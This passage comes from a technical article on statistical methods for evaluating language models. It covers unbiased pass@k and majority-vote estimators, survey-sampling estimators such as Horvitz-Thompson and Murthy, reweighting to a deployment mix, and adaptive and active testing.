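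On a single item, the unbiased estimator can be less accurate than the plug-in. With ten attempts and $k=5$, its root mean squared error is 21 percentage points against 23 for the plug-in when $p=0.3$, but 29 against 25 when $p=0.05$. Averaging over items reduces the noise but not the bias, so over 100 items with $p=0.05$, the error is 2.9 points for the unbiased estimator and 4.5 for the plug-in. The unbiased estimator is the right default because evaluators nearly always report pass@k for a whole benchmark.

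### No unbiased estimate exists when k is larger than n

The formulas need at least $k$ attempts per item, as does any other unbiased estimator. With $n$ attempts, the expected value of any estimator is a weighted sum of terms $p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$, so it is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$. The targets $p^k$ and $1-(1-p)^k$ are polynomials of degree $k$. Two polynomials that agree for every $p$ between 0 and 1 must have the same degree, so if $k>n$, no estimator has the right expected value for every $p$.

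More items do not help the evaluator estimate pass@2 from one attempt per item either, unless she makes an assumption about the items. Suppose she makes one attempt at each of a million items and half of the attempts pass. If the model has a 50% chance of passing each item, pass@2 is 75%. If it always passes half of the items and never passes the others, pass@2 is 50%. She cannot distinguish these cases from her data, because in both the model passes about half of the items on a single attempt.

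Evaluators may still need to estimate pass@k for large $k$, for instance when many users will try to get a model to produce something forbidden. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do this by assuming that success probabilities across items follow a Beta distribution. They choose its parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the observed counts of passes as likely as possible, then average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution. Judged against estimates from 10,000 attempts per problem, their method was at least as accurate as earlier ones at every sampling budget they tried. A common earlier method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the average pass@k against the logarithm of $k$. Its errors at different $k$ are correlated because they come from the same attempts, and a pattern that holds at small $k$ may not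 hold at large $k$.

At large $k$, the success rate over $k$ attempts depends almost entirely on how many items are nearly impossible for the model. A few attempts at each item give very little information about this number, so the prediction relies on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution near zero.

### Majority voting

Averaging over subsets works for any rule that scores $k$ attempts together, as long as their order doesn't matter. One such rule is self-consistency, which takes the most frequent of $k$ answers to a question. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) apply the method to this rule and call the result Plurality-U.

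With majority voting, the number of correct answers is no longer enough to estimate the success rate. The rate also depends on how many of the wrong answers agree, which can't be recovered from a log that records only right and wrong. In their example, a model has given 20 valid answers to a question, and 8 are correct. The evaluator draws nine of the 20 at random and takes a vote, breaking ties at random. If all 12 wrong answers are the same, the correct answer needs five of the nine votes and wins 20.5% of the time. If the wrong answers all differ, two votes are enough, and the correct answer wins 97.8% of the time.

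If the log records how often each answer occurred, Plurality-U is the exact average of the voting result over all subsets of size $k$. It is unbiased by the same proof given above for pass@k, and its variance again follows from the law of total variance. When the set of possible answers is fixed and finite, the counts are a complete sufficient statistic, so Plurality-U is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of voting accuracy on fresh answers.

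Listing the subsets is impractical for large pools, since 64 stored answers contain more than $10^{18}$ subsets of size 33. Gui and colleagues count them instead. For each possible number $r$ of correct answers in the subset, their program adds the wrong answers one category at a time. It counts the ways to fill the remaining $k-r$ places without any wrong answer getting more than $r$ votes, and tracks how many wrong answers tie with the correct one at $r$ votes. They timed this on 50 questions from five pools, with 9, 17 and 33 votes. The exact calculation was faster than drawing 10,000 random subsets in all 15 combinations of pool and number of votes, and faster than drawing 2,000 in all but one, which involved a pool whose questions had a median of 22 different answers. Drawing 2,000 subsets also added a root mean squared error of 0.2 to 0.6 points, which the exact method avoids.

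For logs without the answer counts, they derive the lowest and highest voting accuracy that the log allows. They tested these bounds on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with four model configurations and nine votes:

| What the log records | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 16.3 to 33.5 points |
| Also how many outputs were invalid | 11.4 to 21.5 points |
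| Also how many answer options each question had | 7.8 to 14.0 points |

These intervals are too wide for most decisions, and more questions would not narrow them because the width comes from missing records. To test whether 17 votes beat 9, Gui and colleagues required the same pattern of wrong answers for both, which narrowed the intervals on SuperGPQA by a median of 77.7%. All four intervals for the average gain still included zero, because the actual gains were only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Keeping the answers themselves takes little effort and settles whether 17 votes beat 9.

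The counts also depend on which outputs the evaluator treats as the same answer. For one small mathematics model, voting accuracy fell from 54.9% to 37.4% when the evaluator kept only the last boxed expression instead of parsing each output with a mathematical checker.

### Using the model's probability for the right answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice item directly, it assigns a probability to each option before picking one. If the evaluator can read these probabilities, she can score the item by the probability $p_i$ of the correct option instead of sampling an answer and recording a pass or fail $z_i$. Since $E[z_i \mid \text{item } i] = p_i$, this is the same averaging step as before, and it removes all the variance that comes from the model's answers. In Miller's example of evenly spread success probabilities, this reduces the total variance by two thirds, which repeated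 sampling could only approach.

Knowing $p_i$ instead of estimating it also removes the limit on $k$, because the evaluator can calculate $1-(1-p_i)^k$ for any $k$ without bias.

The probabilities must come from the process being measured, at the temperature used in practice. Rescaling them to add up to one over the listed options changes the target if the model sometimes answers with something else. Giving full marks whenever the correct option has the highest probability instead measures success at temperature zero. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. Scoring by that probability is still unbiased and never increases the variance, but the score still varies with the reasoning sampled.

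### What makes the estimates wrong

The formulas fail, for example, when a cache returns a stored answer each time a question is repeated. Ten "attempts" are then ten copies of one answer, so the number of successes $c$ is either 0 or 10. If the model's success probability is 0.3, the estimate of pass@5 averages 0.3 instead of 0.832, and the estimate of pass^5 averages 0.3 instead of 0.002.

Less extreme dependence is harder to notice. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) considers runs that share a hidden condition, such as a prompt template or the state of a cache, and are independent once that condition is fixed. The probability that all $k$ runs succeed is then at least the overall success rate to the power $k$, and usually higher. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bases the formulas on exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, under which every ordering of the same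 results is equally likely. Exchangeability holds if each attempt starts from a reset environment, but not if an earlier attempt leaves a booking in the database that conflicts with a later one.

Exchangeable attempts give an unbiased estimate only if attempts in deployment share conditions in the same way as attempts in the test. Suppose an agent relies on an outside service that works on half of all days, and the agent always succeeds when the service works and always fails when it is down. Ten attempts on one day all pass or all fail, so the estimate of pass^5 averages 50%. That is the correct probability of success on five requests made on the same day, but the probability for requests on five separate days is about 3%. An evaluator reading someone else's logs often can't tell whether the attempts shared conditions. For example, none of the datasets that Gui and colleagues used records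 random seeds, so nobody can check from the logs whether the answers were generated independently.

The formulas also do not apply to attempts that build on earlier ones, such as code repair after an error message. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attempts.

A cruder mistake is to count unit tests as attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe code that sets $n$ to the number of unit tests run on a single submission and $c$ to the number that passed. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests then has a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 has a pass@5 of 1.000, although both submissions failed. In their simulated benchmark, counting tests gave three agents scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while counting whole attempts gave 0.00 to 0.13. They call the mistake current practice, but they examine only their own benchmark's code, so how common it is elsewhere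 remains unknown. Their name for the corrected score, "reliability@k", is misleading because the score is still the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, is more suitable for an engineer who needs the agent to work every time.

### How much precision the averaging adds

Averaging over subsets reduces only the variance that comes from the attempts, and the differences between items are often larger. Take 100 items, ten attempts at each, and pass@5 as the target. Let the success probabilities follow the Beta distribution that Wang found to fit, with an average of 50%. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

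| How the evaluator uses the attempts | For the population of items | For these 100 items only |
|---|---|---|
| First five attempts only | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Two separate batches of five, averaged | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| All 252 subsets of five | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited attempts | 3.4 | 0 |

For generalized accuracy, the minimum-variance estimator is a tenth of a point better than splitting the attempts into two batches. It is worth using because it takes no extra effort, but 20 more items would improve precision more. The estimator's advantage is larger when the evaluator cares only about the items she ran.

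### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k. For items scored pass or fail, they average the estimate $(c+1)/(n+2)$, which assumes in advance that all success probabilities are equally likely, and report it with a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. With $n$ attempts at each item, their score is

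$$\mu = \frac{1}{n+2} + \frac{n}{n+2}\,\bar z ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the plain pass rate. With equal numbers of attempts, $\mu$ always ranks models in the same order as the pass rate.

They ran 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per problem, and measured how many attempts it took for the ranking of the models to settle into its final order. On the Harvard-MIT tournament problems, this took 44 attempts on average with their score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On the Brown University competition problems, it took 27 and 49.

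The final order in this comparison ranked models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts. As expected, average accuracy on fewer attempts predicts this ranking better than pass@k does, because pass@k measures something else. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of passing each item, and another always passes 60% of the items and never passes the rest. The second has the higher average accuracy (60% against 50%), but the first has the higher pass@5 (97% against 60%). Someone who can check the answers and keep a good one should prefer the first model, and the two rankings would still disagree however many attempts were sampled.

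The Bayesian score is also biased, which is the problem Chen and colleagues insisted on avoiding. A model with a pass rate of 90% scores 77% after four attempts per item and 89% after 80, so scores based on different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

Hariri and colleagues make a stronger case that the estimate is noisy. When $k$ equals $n$, a single lucky pass moves an item's estimate from 0 to 1, and many published scores use a $k$ close to $n$. The overlap formula above is a closed formula for the variance of pass@k, although they say none exists. It contains the unknown $p$, but for a benchmark with many independent items, the spread of the item estimates gives a standard error directly.

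Bayesian methods can also estimate pass@k rather than replace it. With the same uniform starting assumption, 3 passes in 10 attempts give an average pass@5 of 0.819. The method also works when $k$ is larger than $n$, where no unbiased estimator exists, but the starting assumption can then outweigh the data. After 10 failures in 10 attempts, the uniform assumption gives an average pass@100 of 0.90, even if the model can never pass the item.

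## What changes when items repeat or are drawn with unequal chances?

So far, the evaluator has given every item in the bank the same chance and drawn each one at most once. A script that picks items at random without recording earlier picks will sometimes repeat an item. An evaluator looking for failures may favour items that seem hard. The plain pass rate is still unbiased when items repeat, but it is no longer the best estimator. Unequal chances usually bias it.

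### Items drawn more than once

Suppose the script makes $n$ draws with replacement from a bank of $N$ equally likely items, and the model's result $z_i$ on an item never varies. The obvious estimate is the average over all $n$ draws, which counts an item twice if it came up twice. This average is unbiased and has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2=\theta(1-\theta)$.

How often an item came up has nothing to do with whether the model passes it, so Rao-Blackwellisation can remove that randomness. Let $s$ be the set of distinct items in the sample, $d$ their number, and $r_i$ the number of times item $i$ came up. Given $s$, every $r_i$ has the same expected value by symmetry, and the $r_i$ add up to $n$, so that value is $n/d$. Hence

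$$E\left[\frac1n\sum_{i\in s} r_i z_i \,\Big|\, s\right] = \frac1d\sum_{i\in s} z_i .$$

The improved estimator counts each distinct item once, as Basu (1958) showed in *On sampling with and without replacement* and Raj and Khamis (1958) showed in *Some Remarks on Sampling with Replacement*. Raj and Khamis also showed that the result holds when the sampler keeps drawing until she has a set number of distinct items.

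To find the size of the gain, note that an item escapes all $n$ draws with probability $(1-1/N)^n$. The expected number of distinct items is therefore $N[1-(1-1/N)^n]$, which is about 316 for 500 draws from a bank of 500. Given $d$, the distinct items are an ordinary random sample of size $d$ without replacement. Applying the finite-bank formula and averaging over $d$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}\big(N\,E[1/d]-1\big).$$

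The average of $1/d$ has a neat form. Number the items from 1 to $N$ in random order. The first item drawn has the highest number among the $d$ distinct items with probability $1/d$. But the numbers drawn are independent and uniform, so the overall probability that no later draw beats the first is $\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac1N\left(\frac jN\right)^{n-1}$. Substituting this for $E[1/d]$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\left(\frac jN\right)^{n-1}.$$

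With $N=n=500$, the sum is 0.582, so the variance is 0.583 times $\sigma^2/500$, or about 42% lower. For a model with 70% bank accuracy, the standard error drops from 2.05 to 1.56 percentage points.

Counting each distinct item once helps much less when the sample covers little of the bank. Fifty draws from the same 500 items contain about 48 distinct ones, so ignoring repeats lowers the variance by less than 5%. *On Averaging Over Distinct Units in Sampling with Replacement* (Korwar and Serfling, 1970) derives an exact expression and finds that the relative benefit grows with the fraction of the bank sampled.

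The script need not waste 184 runs, because the evaluator can store each result and reuse it when the item comes up again. Raj and Khamis pointed out that costs usually depend on the number of distinct units. The fair comparison is therefore with 316 items drawn without replacement, which gives almost exactly the same precision.

If she instead reruns the model each time and its answers vary, the theorem does not apply, because the second attempt gives new information about the item. Averaging the attempts at each item and then averaging over items reduces the variance from the items but increases the variance from the answers, since items with one attempt count as much as items with three. For 500 draws from 500 items, the total variance falls by about 10% if items and answers contribute equally to it, as in Wang's fitted distribution, but rises by about 21% if the model has the same chance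 of success on every item.

### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

Let $q_i$ be item $i$'s selection probability, the chance that it is picked on the first draw. Suppose a bank has three items, A, B and C, with selection probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The evaluator draws two items without replacement, rescaling the probabilities of the remaining two to add to one before the second draw. If the model would pass A and B but not C, bank accuracy is 67%, but the plain pass rate averages 76% because the sample usually includes A.

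The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, corrects this with inverse-probability weighting. Let $\pi_i$ be the inclusion probability, the chance that item $i$ appears anywhere in the sample. Then

$$\hat\theta_{HT} = \frac1N\sum_{i\in s}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Item $i$ contributes $z_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $z_i$ and the estimator is unbiased. Every item must have some chance of inclusion, and the evaluator must know these chances.

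In the three-item bank, A is in the sample if it comes first, or if it comes second after B or C:

$$\pi_A = 0.5 + 0.3\times\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.2\times\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.839 .$$

The other inclusion probabilities are 0.675 for B and 0.486 for C. If the evaluator draws A and C and the model passes only A, the estimate is $1/(3\times0.839)$, or 0.40.

Draws with replacement are simpler, because the inclusion probability is $1-(1-q_i)^n$. *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (Braams, 2026) describes this weighting and a Rao-Blackwellised alternative, which replaces each item's count with its expected value given the set of distinct items drawn. With unequal chances, these expected counts are no longer all $n/d$. Suppose that three draws from the bank above produce only A and C. Then A came up twice with probability 0.71 and once with probability 0.29, so its expected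 count is 1.71. Braams found no closed formula, but a program can compute the expected counts exactly by adding one item at a time.

### Des Raj's estimator and Murthy's improvement

Des Raj proposed a different estimator in 1956. It uses the order of the draws and needs only the selection probabilities. For two draws, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the results in the order drawn and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the selection probabilities of those items. He averages two unbiased estimates:

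$$t_1=\frac{z_1}{Nq_1},\qquad t_2=\frac1N\left(z_1+z_2\,\frac{1-q_1}{q_2}\right).$$

The estimate $t_1$ uses only the first item. The estimate $t_2$ adds the first item's known result to an estimated total for the items still in the bank, which is the second item's result divided by its chance of being selected from those items.

If the evaluator draws A (a pass) and then C (a fail), $t_1=0.67$ and $t_2=0.33$, and the Des Raj estimate is 0.50. If she draws C and then A, $t_1=0$ and $t_2=0.53$, and the estimate is 0.27. The items and results are the same, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.27 is only noise from the order of the draws.

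M. N. Murthy removed it in 1957 by averaging over the possible orders, weighted by their probabilities. The order A, C has probability $0.5\times0.2/0.5=0.2$, and the order C, A has probability $0.2\times0.5/0.8=0.125$. His estimate is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.50+0.125\times0.267}{0.2+0.125}=0.41 .$$

For a sample of any size, it can be written as

$$\hat\theta_M=\frac1N\sum_{i\in s} z_i\,\frac{P(s\mid i\text{ first})}{P(s)} .$$

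This is Rao-Blackwellisation with the labelled set of results as the sufficient statistic, so Murthy's estimator is unbiased and never has a higher variance than Des Raj's. It is not the best unbiased estimator, though. These are the standard errors for two draws from the three-item bank, in percentage points:

| Items the model would pass | Des Raj | Murthy | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
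| A and B | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| A, B and C | 22.0 | 18.5 | 11.7 |

Murthy's estimator beats Des Raj's in both rows, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimator beats Murthy's when the model passes everything. As with the guesses about individual items, the Lehmann-Scheffé theorem can't be used to identify the best estimator, because the labelled set is not complete. It is not complete because the difference between the Murthy and Horvitz-Thompson estimates averages zero for every possible bank but is not always zero. In *A New Approach to Inference in Multi-Survey Studies with Unknown Population Size*, Vincent and Muthukumarana (2015) trace the sufficiency result to Basu in 1969 and the proof of incompleteness to Cassel and coauthors in 1977.

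Both estimators can also give impossible values. If the model passes every item and the evaluator draws B and C, Murthy's estimate is 137% and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 118%. A common remedy is to divide the weighted passes by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. This gives 100% whenever the model passes every sampled item. It also introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, which seems worth accepting in a benchmark report.

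Unequal chances also mean that drawing without replacement is not always better. Naiman and Torcaso (2016), in *To replace or not to replace in finite population sampling*, compared it with drawing with replacement for a family of designs in which every draw has the same selection probabilities. Drawing with replacement gave a more reliable estimate for some sets of probabilities. In a large bank of $N$ items, drawing without replacement is guaranteed to be at least as good if the two smallest selection probabilities add up to at least about $1.5/N$. With equal chances, they add up to $2/N$.

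### Computing the average over orders

A sample of 20 items has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, so adding them up one by one is out of the question. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, give two ways around this. One is an exact sum over subsets, of which a sample of 20 has about a million. That works for 20 items but not for 100. The other is a single integral, which a computer can evaluate numerically for large samples:

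$$P(s)=\int_0^1\prod_{i\in s}\left(1-u^{q_i/Q}\right)du ,$$

where $Q$ is the total selection probability of the items not in the sample. To get $P(s\mid i\text{ first})$, leave out the factor for item $i$.

The formula comes from treating the draws as a race in which each item has a random finishing time, exponentially distributed with mean $1/q_i$. The finishing order has the same distribution as successive draws without replacement, and $s$ is the sample if all its members finish before any other item. For A and C, where $Q=0.3$, the integral is $1-0.375-0.6+0.3=0.325$, which matches the sum over the two orders above. Leaving out the factor for A gives 0.4, so A gets a weight of $0.4/0.325=1.23$, and dividing by 3 gives 0.41 again.

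Kool and colleagues derived this "unordered set estimator" while looking for better ways to train models, then found that it is a special case of Murthy's estimator. They show that averaging over orders gives the same result for Des Raj's kind of estimator as for one that uses only the first draw. In the example, the first-draw estimator gives 0.67 for the order A, C and 0 for the order C, A, and their weighted average is again 0.41.

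Their experiments measured the variance of training gradients rather than test scores, but they show when avoiding repeats matters. With 100 possible outcomes and four samples, the log variance was 6.29 for the unordered set estimator and 6.65 for a comparable method that sampled with replacement. With $10^{20}$ outcomes, repeats hardly ever occur, and the log variances were 7.05 and 7.06.

### Correcting the bank's mix to the mix in deployment

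Inverse-probability weighting can also correct for a bank whose mix of tasks differs from the mix users bring. Suppose a bank contains 80% easy items and 20% hard ones, and the model passes 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. Its pass rate on the bank is $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.40=84\%$. If users bring easy and hard tasks equally often, its deployment success rate is $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.40=67.5\%$.

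To estimate the second figure from a sample of the bank, the evaluator weights each item by its type's share in use divided by its share in the sample. Easy items get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and hard items a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. If $\bar z_t$ is the pass rate on the $n_t$ items of type $t$, this is the same as

$$\hat\theta_{\text{dep}}=\sum_t w_t\,\bar z_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{dep}})=\sum_t w_t^2\,\frac{\theta_t(1-\theta_t)}{n_t},$$

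where $\theta_t$ is the true success rate on type $t$ and the items of each type are independent draws from the tasks of that type.

Reweighting increases the variance. With 80 easy and 20 hard items, the standard error is 2.9 points for the 84% figure and 5.6 points for the reweighted 67.5%, because the 20 hard items now get half the weight. The reweighted figure is still far better than 84%, which is 16.5 points too high for these users. An evaluator who knows the deployment mix before testing can lower the standard error to 3.8 points by running 50 items of each type. If she sampled in the bank's proportions instead, she would need about 219 items to get the same precision.

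The variance is smallest when $n_t$ is proportional to $w_t\sqrt{\theta_t(1-\theta_t)}$, a rule known as Neyman allocation. The resulting split differs slightly from the deployment mix. Here it assigns 69 of the 100 runs to hard items, whose results are less predictable, and gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

Neyman allocation requires the success rates that the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead uses a surrogate, a second model that answers each item ten times. The method groups items by how much the surrogate's answers vary in meaning and assigns more of the labeling budget to the groups with more variation. Within each group, it draws items with equal chances and applies the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

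The weights $w_t$ are usually the weakest part of the calculation. If the true share of easy tasks in the example is 60% instead of 50%, the deployment success rate is 73%, which is 5.5 points higher, and a standard error computed from the test results won't reflect this difference. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the mix in deployment the "operational profile". Its experiments had no real usage data, so they set the weights by benchmark dataset size. That is reasonable for comparing statistical methods, but dataset sizes reflect how many questions the curators wrote, so a company that used them would be reporting bank accuracy instead of the deployment success rate. Logs of past requests, where they exist, are a much better source of weights.

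### Sampling to find failures: the DeepSample study

Software engineers have long chosen tests according to expected use, a practice called operational testing. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) adapted it to neural networks with a sampler called DeepEST, which is designed to both estimate accuracy and find many failures. *DeepSample* (2024) extended this to a family of samplers. Both papers aimed to reduce the number of labels needed, since a person had to determine the right answer for each sampled input.

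In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tested seven samplers on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify texts as positive or negative. They used three datasets: SST-2 (1,821 items, 92% accuracy), IMDb (50,000 film reviews, 89%) and a set of 3,000 IMDb reviews (90%). Most of the samplers chose which items to favour using either the model's confidence or the entropy of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty. The study used budgets of 50 to 800 items, with 30 repetitions each, and recorded the error of the accuracy estimate and the number of failures found.

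On accuracy, simple random sampling was among the best. So was a gradient-based method, which adjusts how it divides the budget as results come in. A stratified sampler had clearly the largest errors. On failures, the order was very different. These are the average numbers of failures found in 200 tests when the samplers used confidence:

| Sampler | SST-2 | IMDb (3,000) | IMDb (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
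| Simple random | 16.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 |
| Gradient-based | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepEST | 35.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Stratified | 70.0 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Unequal chances, with replacement | 85.3 | 74.5 | 78.8 |

The last row probably overstates how many different failures the sampler found. With 800 tests on SST-2, the sampler recorded an average of 350.5 failures, but at 92.25% accuracy the dataset contains only about 141 failing items, so the count must include some items repeatedly. DeepEST, which never repeats an item, found about 75 failures in 800 tests, compared with 60 for simple random sampling. Asgari and colleagues rank the sampler with replacement among the best for exposing failures, but counting only distinct failures might change that ranking.

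A sampler can find many more failures without giving a better estimate. Suppose a model fails 80 of the 200 items it is unsure about and 20 of the 800 it is confident about. A simple random sample of 200 items contains 20 failures on average and has a standard error of 1.9 points. A properly weighted sample of 88 unsure and 112 confident items contains 38 failures on average and lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. A weighted sample of 180 unsure and 20 confident items contains more than 70 failures on average, but its standard error is 2.8 points. Each confident item in that sample represents 40 items in the bank, so one failure among them moves the estimate by 4 points. The stratified sampler's many failures and large errors resemble this last case.

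The small differences in accuracy between the better samplers mean little, because an error estimated from 30 repetitions is itself uncertain by about 13% and the study covers only one model and one binary classification task. The study also used existing datasets, so the accuracy it calls "operational" is actually bank accuracy.

Computing DistilBERT's confidence requires running it on every item first. This adds little to the cost when the main expense is human labeling, but in agent benchmarks the main expense is running the model. The evaluator then needs another guide to difficulty, such as a cheaper model or an earlier version's results. If she has no good guide and wants only an accurate score, simple random sampling without replacement is hard to improve on.

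## Can the next item be chosen from earlier results without bias?

So far, the evaluator has mostly fixed the selection probabilities before testing began. She could instead use adaptive selection, which means choosing the next item based on the model's results so far. If the model passes one arithmetic question after another, for example, she might choose a different kind of question because she would learn little from more of them. But adaptive selection can badly bias the pass rate.

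Suppose a bank has equal numbers of arithmetic and coding items. The model passes 90% of the arithmetic items and 30% of the coding items, so bank accuracy is 60%. A script stays with a topic after a pass and switches after a fail. It then leaves arithmetic after 10% of runs there and leaves coding after 70% of runs there. In the long run, the share of runs spent on arithmetic is $0.7/(0.7+0.1)=87.5\%$, and the plain pass rate tends to

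$$0.875\times0.9+0.125\times0.3=0.825 .$$

That is 22.5 points too high, and more testing won't reduce the gap. The opposite rule is to stay in the same category after a failure, in order to find more failures. Under that rule, three quarters of the runs are on coding and the pass rate is 45%.

Computing a pass rate for each topic and averaging the two removes this bias in the long run, but not in a short test. Suppose the script starts with arithmetic and makes two runs. If the first run fails, the script moves on, and the arithmetic pass rate stays at 0%. If the first run passes, the script tests arithmetic again, which can only lower the rate or leave it at 100%. For a topic with success rate $p$, the average pass rate is therefore $p(1+p)/2$, which is 85.5% for arithmetic instead of 90%.

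### Weighting by the recorded chance

Inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias, provided that every item keeps some chance of selection at every draw and the script records that chance. Let $q_t(j)$ be the probability of picking item $j$ at draw $t$. It may depend in any way on the earlier results. Let $I_t$ be the item actually picked. For draws with replacement, each draw gives an estimate of its own:

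$$\phi_t=\frac{z_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)} .$$

Fix everything that happened before draw $t$. The probabilities $q_t$ are then known numbers, so the average of $\phi_t$ over the next pick is

$$E[\phi_t\mid\text{past}]=\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_t(j)\,\frac{z_j}{N\,q_t(j)}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_j=\theta .$$

This holds for every possible set of earlier results, so it also holds on average over all of them. The mean of $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ is therefore unbiased when $n$ is fixed. The argument requires only that the rule set the probabilities for each draw before the result of that draw is known. The errors at different draws are also uncorrelated, because the next error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the variances of the draws add.

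The stay-or-switch script can be repaired by randomizing its choices and weighting the results. At each step, it follows its old rule with probability 0.8 and does the opposite with probability 0.2, then picks an item from the chosen topic with equal probability. Each topic makes up half the bank, so a result gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ if the script followed the rule and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ if it did not. After a pass in arithmetic, the next weighted result averages $0.8\times0.625\times0.9+0.2\times2.5\times0.3=0.6$, which is the pass rate for the whole bank. The unweighted pass rate would still tend to 72%.

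The repaired estimate is unbiased but not very precise. With 100 draws, its standard error is about 6.2 points, compared with 4.9 points for 100 draws with equal chances. Adaptive selection is only worthwhile if the rule is more likely to choose items whose results reduce the error of the estimate, but this rule usually chooses arithmetic, the more predictable topic.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, applied this approach to image classifiers and other models of the time, for which the main cost was labeling the test data. Their method draws without replacement. As with Des Raj's estimator, draw $m$ gives the unbiased estimate

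$$a_m=\frac1N\left(\sum_{s<m}z_{I_s}+\frac{z_{I_m}}{q_m(I_m)}\right),$$

where $q_m$ now covers only the items still in the bank. Any fixed weights that add up to one can combine these estimates without bias. Kossen and colleagues use weights that grow with $m$, taken from earlier work on active learning. The result is a weighted pass rate, $\frac1n\sum_m v_m z_{I_m}$, with

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m(I_m)}-1\right).$$

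If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked at each draw, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the plain pass rate. In a sample of four from a bank of ten, an item that was twice as likely to be picked as under equal chances gets a weight of 0.67 if it was drawn first and 0.5 if it was drawn fourth. The correction is weaker for early draws because an item not picked in the first draw can still be picked in the next three.

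Active testing trains a surrogate, a second model that predicts where the tested model will go wrong, and picks items in proportion to their predicted loss. A minimum selection probability keeps any weight from becoming very large. On the simpler image datasets, active testing needed about a quarter of the labels that sampling with equal probability needed to reach the same estimation error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half. Picking items by the tested model's own uncertainty and leaving the results unweighted clearly overstated the model's error.

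These savings are in median squared error, which can hide the rare large errors that matter for pass-or-fail scores. If item $j$ fails with probability $f_j$, the mean square of one weighted draw is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j f_j/q_j$. Picking in proportion to $f_j$ makes this equal to the average failure rate, and so does picking every item with equal probability. Picking in proportion to $f_j$ therefore has no advantage in mean squared error, because an item that seemed safe but fails gets a very large weight. Picking in proportion to $\sqrt{f_j}$ does better, lowering the standard error for 100 draws in the two-topic bank from 4.9 points to 4.2.

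### Factorized Active Querying

Predictions can do more than guide the choice of items. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also use them as guesses for every item in the bank, as in the estimator $\hat\theta_a$ above, and update the guesses after each answer. They call the method Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). Its estimate from draw $t$ is the predicted bank mean plus a weighted correction:

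$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)},$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the predicted chance of a pass on item $j$, based only on draws before $t$. Given the past, the correction averages to $\theta$ minus the predicted mean, so $\phi_t$ is unbiased however poor the predictions are. The final estimate is the average of all $n$ values of $\phi_t$.

The predictions come from a factor model, which gives each language model a short list of numbers $u$ for its abilities and each item a list $v$ for the abilities it requires. The predicted chance of a pass is $1/(1+e^{-u\cdot v})$. Wu and colleagues fit both lists to the results of older models. For a new model, they keep the item lists fixed, start $u$ at the older models' average and adjust it after every answer.

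If the predicted chances $p_j$ were exactly right, the variance of one draw would be

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{q_j}.$$

As in Neyman allocation, the probabilities that minimize this are proportional to $\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$, so the rule favours items near a 50% chance. These are the standard errors for 100 draws from the two-topic bank, when the evaluator can predict the success rate of each topic but nothing about individual items:

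| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal chances, no predictions | 4.9 points |
| Equal chances, with predictions | 3.9 points |
| Chances proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, with predictions | 3.8 points |

Almost all of the gain here comes from the predictions rather than the choice of items. The choice matters more when the results of some items are nearly certain and those of others are not.

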